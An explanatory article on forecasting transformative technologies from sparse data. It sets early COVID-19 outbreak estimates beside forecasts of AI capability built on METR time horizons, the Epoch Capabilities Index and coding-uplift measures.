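# Forecasting transformative technologies from sparse data under rapid change

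## What makes these forecasts hard

Technology forecasters estimate what a technology will be able to do, by when, and how widely people will use it. For most technologies, they have decades of data on prices, sales and performance. A transformative technology, one that changes the economy and ordinary life about as much as steam power did, requires large decisions while that record is still short. The candidate forecasters now debate is artificial intelligence (AI). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, an American policy research institute. The researchers say that language models drafted most of the text and that they checked it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they find that expert estimates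 of when it will arrive have moved over five years from mid-century towards the near term.

Forecasting the spread of a new virus in its first weeks is much like forecasting a new technology. Growth is multiplicative, the records are few and late, and nobody has yet shown which equation describes the growth. COVID-19 is also a useful case because forecasters recorded their predictions in early 2020 and the outcomes arrived within weeks, whereas most of the outcomes that matter for AI are still to come.

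### A ministry in 2020, an analyst in 2026

A health ministry in February 2020 might have wanted to forecast how many hospital beds its country would need in April. Its statisticians would have had a few weeks of daily case counts. Each count covered people who fell ill, sought a test and tested positive, so it missed mild cases and trailed infections by a week or more. The equations for contagion that epidemiologists had used since the 1920s would have helped, but their parameters for this virus were still guesses.

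The AI analyst in late 2026 has about twenty frontier models (those among the most capable when released) to work with. They span about seven years, and the tests have changed over that time. AI models soon score close to full marks on any new benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published new results on 20 November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The analyst's client wants to know when AI will be able to run a month-long software project, but the analyst has no equations like the epidemiologists' to work from.

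### The vocabulary of a forecast

Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January 2026, the best model on METR's software tests could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a person about five hours. That task length had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019. A *doubling time* is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If there are 100 cases on Monday and 200 on Thursday, the doubling time is three days.

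Two doublings in a year turn five hours into 20, so the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. This is a *projection*, a statement of what follows if stated assumptions hold. Here the assumption is that the trend continues. Cotra's *forecast*, her view of what would probably happen, was 24 hours, because she suspected that growth had sped up. She also gave a *prediction interval*, a range that a forecaster expects to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40, so she saw a 60% chance that the outcome would fall between them. About five weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative.

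A *scenario* is one detailed path among many. A well-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in 2025. On its fast path, by late 2026 AI models would handle software tasks that take people months. Scenarios are easily confused with forecasts, and the technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls *AI 2027* a scenario in some sentences and a forecast in others. A scenario can be useful without being likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible, grave contingencies without first agreeing on the odds.

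*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on seven of every ten days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because even a sound 60% interval misses four times in ten.

Forecasters also face *model uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which equation or set of assumptions is right, as opposed to uncertainty about the numbers inside one model. The ministry may know the current growth rate to within a few per cent and still not know whether growth will stay exponential into April. AI analysts have the same problem. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Three of the measures showed acceleration, and for each of those, several different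 accelerating curves predicted the later data well. A prediction interval computed from any one curve doesn't include the uncertainty about which curve is right.

### Reading a time horizon

Cotra's hours come from METR's *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate. The AI model then attempts each task six times as an agent, which means that it has tools and can work through many steps. To the results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short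 tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the chance is 80%, and it is always shorter than h. With β = 1, a value chosen for illustration, it is a quarter of h, so a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a 3-hour horizon at 80%.

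A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

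Handing the model every job shorter than its horizon would also be a mistake. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR's whole suite contained in early 2026. The same author warns that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen is about two minutes.

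Even within software, the people timed to set each task's length are new to the project, more like freelance contractors than the engineers who wrote the code. The tasks are also tidy, with success criteria that a program can check. Real work seldom is, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for the company's agents on in-house research tasks of only two to four hours.

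The estimates are also imprecise. METR's 95% interval for the 12-hour figure ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR cannot tell how far a model's ability extends without tasks that it fails. METR marked all estimates above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that call for judgment.

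Imprecise measurements affect growth rates less than they affect single readings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, carrying the uncertainty in human task times through to the results, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also could not rule out that the trend is distorted because METR's stronger testers timed its harder tasks.

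The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can add a little difficulty or a lot, depending on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

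### Reading the Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure AI forecasters rely on is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. This avoids the problem that no one test suits both weak and strong models.

Epoch AI explains how such a combination can work for a smaller index built from mathematics tests. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where σ is the logistic function, θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI estimates the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best reproduce all the answers. Two models that were never given the same test can be compared if other models were given both tests. Epoch AI then rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet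 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes the mathematics index comparable with the ECI.

ECI points are not a natural unit like hours, and the scale's zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. One way to interpret the points is to relate them to METR's 80% time horizon. Naam reports that about five ECI points went with one doubling of that horizon among the models METR has tested, though this is a rule of thumb from a small sample. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, AECI, which METR used in a November 2026 study of the company, according to The Indian Express'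 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

### Four ways for data to be sparse

"Not enough data" covers four different complaints.

The most obvious difficulty is that there are few data points. When METR revised its test suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models, of which 11 counted towards the frontier trend. Epoch AI's curve-fitting exercise started from as few as four or five observations. The ministry has more data, since it gets a new count every day. Each of the AI analyst's data points also rests on a small sample. METR's revised suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them.

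A series can also cover too short a period, even if it has many data points. Hourly case counts from three weeks of an epidemic cover only those three weeks, so forecasters can't use them to learn what happens once people start staying at home. In AI, "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in 2024 and improved faster than their predecessors on three of the four measures that Epoch AI studied. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, too little to detect a change in pace with any confidence. More frequent releases add data points without lengthening the period covered, and Epoch AI warns that they can be mistaken for faster progress.

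Forecasters may also have only one history to observe. By the end of February 2020, the ministry could compare outbreaks and responses in South Korea, Iran and Italy, but AI has developed only once. Around 2024, within a few months, developers began to use more computing power on each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training that rewards success), and had models write out their reasoning. Nobody can rerun that year without one of these changes to see which of them mattered.

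Last, the event may have no precedent. Influenza pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so an epidemiologist in 2020 had earlier cases to draw on, if imperfect ones. No economy has yet automated most of its work. Sarma and colleagues therefore find no resolved AGI forecasts that could be used to check calibration, and the definition of AGI is also unsettled. In one large survey they cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Measuring progress is also difficult because all the tasks in METR's original suite were self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. The METR author therefore sees no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean.

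Waiting gives forecasters more data points and a longer series, but still from only one history. They get a past case of the event only after it has happened.

### Why speed matters

Under steady exponential growth, old data understate the present by a factor of 2^(age ÷ doubling time). Suppose infections double every three days and the ministry's figures are twelve days old. Infections have doubled four times since then, a 16-fold increase, so if the table shows 500 infections, the country now has about 8,000. If the true doubling time is four days, infections have doubled only three times and the answer is 4,000. A one-day error in the doubling time therefore changes the estimate of the present by a factor of two, before any forecast is made. Preparation takes time too. If new hospital beds need six more days to open and infections keep doubling every three days, there will be 64 times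 as many infections as the table shows by the time the beds are ready.

AI changes more slowly, but the data on it are older. If time horizons double every four months, which is close to what METR estimated in January 2026 for models since 2023, a two-hour horizon grows to sixteen hours in a year, and year-old figures are too low by a factor of eight. With the seven-month doubling time that METR found for the whole period since 2019, the factor is only about 3.3.

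Current figures are harder to find than year-old ones. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, sometimes publishes much later, and skips some models. Developers also hold models back. According to The Indian Express, METR's November study found that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released, so an analyst who relied on public measurements that autumn was seeing an earlier state of the technology.

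## Choosing what to measure

The ministry and the analyst can't directly measure the future outcomes they want to forecast, so both rely on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one they care about. The ministry might use confirmed cases to forecast April's demand for hospital beds, and the analyst might use METR's time horizon to forecast when AI will run a month-long software project.

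A forecaster needs to state the link between the proxy and the event. The ministry can write its link as arithmetic. Suppose that 5% of infected people need a hospital bed and that each stays ten days. A steady 1,000 infections a day then leads to 50 admissions a day and 500 occupied beds. If 800 beds fill up instead, the statisticians can separately check the admission rate, the length of stay and the number of infections. The analyst's link is that AI can run projects like this one once the horizon reaches X, but nobody knows what X is.

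### Cases, admissions and deaths

The ministry has three obvious proxies for the spread of the virus. The delays below are rough figures for COVID-19 in early 2020.

| Proxy | Delay after infection | What it misses | Dependence on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | A week or more | Mild and symptomless infections, and anyone who could not get a test | Strong: more tests find more cases |
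| Hospital admissions | About ten days | Everyone who recovers at home, and patients whom full hospitals turn away | Moderate: sick people arrive anyway, but staff need a test to identify the virus |
| Deaths | About three weeks | All survivors, and people who died without a diagnosis | Weaker, except in the first weeks, when few of the dying had tests |

Epidemiologists call the failure to count some infections *under-ascertainment*. It has little effect on an estimate of growth if the missing share stays the same, because confirmed cases then double whenever infections double. But if laboratories find 5% of infections one week and 10% the next, while infections double, confirmed cases quadruple.

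Deaths are harder to miss than cases, but they come late. Suppose that one infected person in a hundred dies, three weeks after infection. One death today then implies about 100 infections three weeks ago. If infections double every three days, they have since doubled seven times, to 12,800. Forecasting demand for hospital beds from admissions requires the fewest assumptions, since only the length of stay must be assumed, but admissions give the ministry less warning than cases do.

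### Sizing the Wuhan outbreak from three travellers

By 16 January 2020 the authorities in Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases. Thailand had found two more in travellers from the city, and Japan one. Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020), in *Report 1*, the first COVID-19 report from Imperial College London, used those three travellers to estimate how many people in Wuhan were ill. If few residents fly abroad in any given week, three cases abroad imply many more at home:

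Total cases = cases detected abroad / p

p = (daily international passengers / population served by the airport) × days from infection to detection

Here p is the chance that any one case travels overseas and is detected there. The team put international traffic from Wuhan at 3,301 passengers a day and the airport's catchment at 19 million people. They assumed detection took ten days, with five or six days of incubation and four or five from first symptoms to hospital. So p = (3,301 / 19,000,000) × 10 = 0.001737, or about one in 576.

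Dividing three by p gives 1,727. The published estimate is slightly lower, at 1,723 cases with symptoms by 12 January, apparently because the team's statistical method leaves out the three travellers. The 95% interval runs from 427 to 4,471. An outbreak of 427 would produce 0.7 detected cases abroad on average, and one of 4,471 nearly eight, so detecting three is plausible for an outbreak of either size.

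That interval covers only the luck of how many cases turn up abroad. It takes the population, the passenger numbers and the ten days as given, so Imai and colleagues also varied some of the inputs:

| Change from the baseline | Estimated cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,723 | 427–4,471 |
| Airport serves 11 million people | 996 | 246–2,586 |
| Detection takes eight days | 2,155 | 535–5,590 |
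| Two cases abroad | 1,149 | 190–3,549 |
| Four cases abroad | 2,298 | 712–5,341 |

Adding or removing one traveller changes the estimate by about 575, and the team revised the report to include Thailand's second case. The estimate could also be too low if some infected residents flew home before anyone detected them, or too high if others went abroad to seek treatment. The team based the incubation period on two related diseases, SARS and MERS, because nobody yet knew it for the new virus.

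Even so, the lowest figure in the table, 190, is more than four times the 44 cases then confirmed worldwide. The team could tell that the official count was far too low, though not whether Wuhan had 1,000 cases or 4,000, and they recommended testing all patients hospitalised with pneumonia in the area. They specified that their estimate covered only people ill enough to need a hospital, so the total number infected, including mild cases, was higher still.

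Three travellers were a better proxy for the size of the outbreak than 41 confirmed patients because finding them did not depend on Wuhan's laboratories. In *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread of the 2019-nCoV*, Wu, Leung and Leung (2020) also worked from exported cases.

The official count rose tenfold in six days, to 440 by 22 January, as Ferguson and the Imperial group noted in their follow-up. If infections had grown at that rate, they would have been doubling in under two days, but wider testing can also produce such a jump, so the count can be a misleading measure of growth. The group's own estimate, based on seven cases abroad, rose to 4,000, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. *Report 2* (2020) cautions against reading even this as a doubling of the outbreak, since there were still very few cases abroad and the dates of first symptoms were incomplete.

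### Test results and real work

For AI, the analyst would like an equivalent of p that converts test results into results at work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, did not claim to provide one. It said that models were improving very fast "in some sense" but could not yet reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant.

METR's tasks have checkable answers and involve nobody else. They also differ from real work in other ways that METR lists and Witkin goes through in *Against the METR graph*: resources are seldom scarce, single mistakes seldom ruin the result, and nothing changes unless the model changes it. METR also rated its 2025 tasks for messiness, and no model tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He also objects that METR drew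 its human testers largely from its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. But METR also paid bonuses for speed, which gave them a reason to work quickly. Witkin's objections to the human times cast doubt on the horizon in hours, but his point about messiness matters more for relating the results to real work, because timing people more accurately would not make the tasks more realistic.

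In METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, the best public models did well on long tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On tasks that need judgment, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason for the difference, given by Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning is easier to apply in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction.

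Two AI companies have published data on their internal work. OpenAI estimated that the unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These rates differ too much for a single formula to convert test results into success rates at work.

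OpenAI's series has the same weakness as a count of confirmed cases. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, just as doctors choose whom to test, and the choice can change over time. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the company warned such changes may explain part of the rise. The figures overstate progress if researchers learned to avoid jobs that agents fail, and understate it if growing trust led them to hand over harder jobs.

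In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company data to argue that the horizon chart greatly overstates what AI can do at work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini Argon. The test-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for failed tools and ambiguous or impossible requests, so the gap would be wider without his adjustment.

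OpenAI's published rates support a figure of about that size. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands, fitting METR's logistic curve to the October rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, before any adjustment. A curve with two parameters can always fit two points, so the fit doesn't test whether the curve is right, and the 16-minute estimate is well outside the range of the data.

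The test horizons on the other side of Naam's comparison are less direct, because they come from the rule of thumb that links ECI scores to horizons. Working back from his ratios gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, while the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The gap also depends on the success rate. A 40-hour working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours above, so the gap at 50% is roughly half as large as the one Naam finds at 80%.

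Some of the gap was expected. Naam notes earlier estimates that a specialist might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Dividing the gap by ten would leave a factor of about three at OpenAI and four at Google. Ambiguous requests account for some of the rest. A human colleague would fail at some of those too, but METR bases its task lengths on people who succeeded.

How much the gap matters depends on whether it is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if ability at real work doubled every four months, it would reach today's test level in 20 months. Naam argues that this ability is growing much more slowly, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon fell further behind the forecasts between June and October. Five months of data from one company, whose staff may have changed what they delegated, is weak evidence of a growth rate.

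METR's own visit to a laboratory led at least one researcher to the opposite view. In *Updates from METR report*, written before Naam's essay, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised and is improving faster. Both could be right, because Davidson is judging how much AI helps researchers and Naam is judging how often it finishes a job unaided. An agent that fails at half its tasks can still save its user a great deal of time.

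### The threshold problem

Even if METR's tasks were perfectly realistic, an analyst would still have to decide what time horizon amounts to automated coding. The AI Futures Project defines an *Automated Coder* as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's forecasters write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that they do not know which time horizon corresponds to this, or whether any finite one does.

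The choice of threshold can matter more than everything else in the forecast. A threshold of ten years of work is 120 times as long as a threshold of one month, a difference of nearly seven doublings. At four months per doubling, the forecast dates are more than two years apart. People also disagree about whether the doubling time will shorten, and this disagreement matters more for more distant thresholds.

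Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem extends beyond time horizons, because no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as a thermometer does. A small gain on a test could therefore be a large gain in usefulness, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, extending the trend line cannot by itself locate the threshold.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues therefore added two yardsticks, coding uplift and revenue. *Coding uplift* is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles at a steady rate, then:

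Months until Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

U is uplift today, U* is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are U = 2, U* = 20 and D = 5. Log₂ 19 is about 4.2, so the wait is 21 months, which gives May 2028. Raising U* to 32, as in the project's full model, adds less than four months, so the threshold matters much less here than it does for time horizons.

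The uncertainty shifts to the current level of uplift. A METR study found uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average uplift of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 4 moves the forecast for the Automated Coder earlier, to September 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 moves it later, to spring 2030. The growth rate also relies on surveys. Anthropic staff reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is his own more cautious judgment.

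OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question close to the definition of an Automated Coder. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A company whose agents had just reached the Automated Coder threshold would answer 100% of its software engineers. The question is hypothetical, but unlike a time horizon, it has a known value at which the threshold is reached.

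An advantage of revenue is that customers pay for AI that does something for them, so no test designer has to decide which tasks are realistic. But revenue also rises when a company sells the same product to more customers and falls when competitors force down prices. The forecaster also still has to decide what level of revenue corresponds to automated coding.

Lifland and colleagues report that the three yardsticks give similar dates, which they find mildly encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three separate forecasts would be, because each yardstick only sets how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder needs. The same model then forecasts when developers will reach that amount.

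Outsiders may also be unable to check uplift. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that AI progress there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. That figure measures the whole company's progress on tests, which can differ from the speed of its programmers. The team discloses in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

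### Writing a question that can be resolved

A question is resolvable if people who disagree about the future would agree, afterwards, on what happened. "Will AI automate coding by 2028?" fails, because both sides could claim to have been right. A forecaster can avoid most such disputes by settling these points in advance:

- Name one quantity and who will publish it. If a company controls the evidence, as Anthropic does for its uplift, decide what outsiders will accept in its place.
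- Fix the version of the measure. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, horizons changed for models that had not, and METR (2026) attributes this mainly to the new tasks and random noise.
- State the success rate and the kind of task. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a model can run out of test tasks at 50% success while still failing many of them at 80% or 95%.
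- Say whether unreleased models count.
- Give separate dates for the event and for its publication. Imperial's estimate of 17 January counted people who had fallen ill by 12 January.
- Choose between the first published figure and the corrected one.
- Decide what happens if the publisher stops or replaces the measure, and estimate how likely that is.
- Forecast the link to the real event as a separate question.

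For the client with the month-long project, the first question could be "By 31 March 2028, will METR publish an 80% time horizon of at least 160 hours, on its November 2026 task suite, for a model released to the public by 31 December 2027?" If METR has stopped using that suite, the question is void. The second question, which links the benchmark result to the client's work, could be "If so, will such a model complete the client's own four-week trial project, to a specification written beforehand, without an engineer stepping in?" An analyst might give the first a probability of 60% and the second 20%, and the client would learn much more from the pair than from the 60% alone.

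## Estimating a growth rate from a few observations

After choosing a proxy, the ministry and the analyst each have a few measurements of it and want to know how fast it is growing. If a quantity x grows exponentially, x(t) = x₀e^(rt), then its natural logarithm follows a straight line, ln x = ln x₀ + rt, whose slope r is the growth rate. So a forecaster fits a line to the logarithms of the measurements and divides ln 2 (about 0.693) by the slope to get the doubling time.

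### Fitting the line

Suppose the ministry counts new cases every other day and gets 100, 170, 230, 410 and 610. The natural logarithms are 4.61, 5.14, 5.44, 6.02 and 6.41. Fitting a line to them by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, gives a slope of 0.225 a day. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the slope, or 0.693 / 0.225 = 3.1 days.

The points don't sit exactly on the line. Their typical miss, s, is 0.067 in logarithms, or about 7% of a count. The standard error of the slope depends on that miss and on how far the dates tᵢ spread around their average t̄:

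SE(r) = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The slope's standard error here is 0.067 / √40, or 0.0106. With five points, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way. The interval for the slope is therefore 0.191 to 0.258, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.7 to 3.6 days.

Two weeks after the last count, the line reaches 14,300 new cases. The variance of the error in that projection, again in logarithms, is:

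s² × [1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where n is the number of points and t* is the target date. The 1 stands for the scatter of the future count itself, 1/n for the uncertain height of the line, and the last term for its uncertain slope. In the example they come to 1, 0.2 and 8.1, so the slope causes 87% of the variance. The 95% interval for the count runs from 7,500 to 27,400, and that is on the assumption that growth stays exponential.

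The formula for the standard error also shows why a longer record helps more than a denser one. Counting every day over the same eight days would cut the slope's standard error by about a fifth, while spreading the same five counts over sixteen days would halve it.

An error that multiplies every observation by the same factor doesn't affect the estimated growth rate, because on a log scale it shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A constant rate of under-ascertainment therefore doesn't bias the estimate. For the same reason, ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changes the doubling times.

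The calculation assumes that each error is independent of the last. Cumulative totals violate this assumption because Tuesday's total includes Monday's. King and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated Ebola outbreaks and found that fitting simple models to cumulative counts produced intervals that were far too narrow. The ministry should therefore fit its line to new cases rather than cumulative totals.

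### Two doubling times for Wuhan

In late January 2020 Li, Guan and colleagues published *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan*, an analysis of the city's first 425 confirmed patients. They estimated growth from patients who fell ill between 10 December and 4 January. They excluded later cases because they expected doctors to find a larger share of infections once the authorities had announced the outbreak. They estimated that cases doubled every 7.4 days, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 14 days.

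Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) estimated a doubling time of 2.3 to 3.3 days in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, first released as a preprint in February. They used data on travel out of Wuhan and on infected people found in other Chinese provinces. Like Imperial's estimate of the outbreak's size, their estimate did not depend on testing in Wuhan. If the number of infected travellers rises in proportion to infections in the city, the two grow at the same rate.

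Over 30 days, infections multiply by about 17 if they double every 7.4 days, and by about 1,700 if they double every 2.8 days, the middle of Sanche's range. A ministry using the slower estimate would have planned for about a hundredth as many patients as the faster one implies.

Sanche's whole range also lies outside Li's 95% interval, which allowed for chance variation in a small sample but not for a change in the share of infections that doctors found. The observed growth rate is the true rate plus the growth rate of that share. If doctors missed a growing share of cases in December, as patients multiplied and no test was available, Li's growth rate would be too low. But this can hardly explain the whole difference, because the share would have had to fall nearly fiftyfold in 25 days to make infections that doubled every 2.8 days appear to double every 7.4. There may also have been an error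 in the other direction, because growth would have looked faster than it was if provinces tested more travellers each week.

*Short-Term Prediction of COVID-19 Using Novel Hybrid Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition* summarises an exponential model of Italy's early outbreak with a growth rate of 0.225 a day, or a doubling time of 3.1 days. The model predicted more than 30,000 confirmed cases by 15 March. Italy, by then in lockdown, reported just under 25,000. Testing was expanding in Italy too, so some of the growth in confirmed cases probably came from increased detection. Still, the reported total fits Sanche's range much better than Li's 7.4 days.

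### From growth rate to reproduction number

The ministry can project April's cases from the growth rate alone if nothing changes. To judge how much contact the country must prevent, it needs the *reproduction number* R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The same growth rate can arise when each person infects a few others quickly or many others slowly. Calculating R from the growth rate therefore also requires the *generation interval*, the time between a person's infection and the infections that he or she causes.

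Wallinga and Lipsitch (2007) derived the connection in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*. Let g(a) be the share of transmissions that happen a days after infection. Today's new infections, I(t), come from people infected at all earlier times:

I(t) = R ∫ I(t − a) g(a) da

If infections grow at rate r, there were e^(−ra) times as many new infections a days ago as there are today. Putting that into the equation and cancelling I(t) from both sides leaves:

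R = 1 / ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da

If every generation interval lasts exactly T days, this becomes R = e^(rT). If the intervals follow an exponential distribution with mean T, it becomes R = 1 + rT, which is much smaller when growth is fast. A gamma distribution, a humped curve that suits most infections better, gives R = (1 + rs²/T)^(T²/s²), where T is the mean and s is the standard deviation.

Li and colleagues used six pairs of patients to estimate the time between one person's symptoms and the next person's, and used this in place of the generation interval. The mean was 7.5 days and the standard deviation 3.4 days. Later in 2020, Ferretti and colleagues estimated a mean generation interval closer to five days. The table shows the results of the gamma formula for both means, assuming the same ratio of standard deviation to mean.

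| Doubling time | Growth rate per day | R if T is 7.5 days | R if T is 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 days (Li) | 0.094 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 3.1 days (Italy) | 0.225 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 2.8 days (middle of Sanche's range) | 0.248 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

The published values, from fuller models, were 2.2 for Li and 5.7 for Sanche, who assumed an interval of six to nine days. To stop an epidemic from growing, a country must prevent a share 1 − 1/R of transmissions, which is about half if R is 1.9 and about four-fifths if R is 4.8. With the shorter interval, the share is only two-thirds even at Sanche's growth rate. The interval estimate from six pairs of patients therefore mattered about as much to the choice of restrictions as thousands of case reports did.

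### Forecasting ten days ahead

Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, forecast the world's cumulative confirmed cases from case counts alone. They published forecasts on social media every ten days, starting when they had only ten data points. They used exponential smoothing, which keeps a running estimate of the current level and growth factor, gives recent observations more weight, and projects by applying the growth factor repeatedly.

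The last column of the table shows the error of a forecaster who simply repeats the latest count.

| Data up to | Forecast for | Forecast | Reported | Error | Error with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 10 February | 209,000 | 43,000 | 388% too high | 77% |
| 10 February | 20 February | 81,000 | 75,000 | 7.7% too high | 43% |
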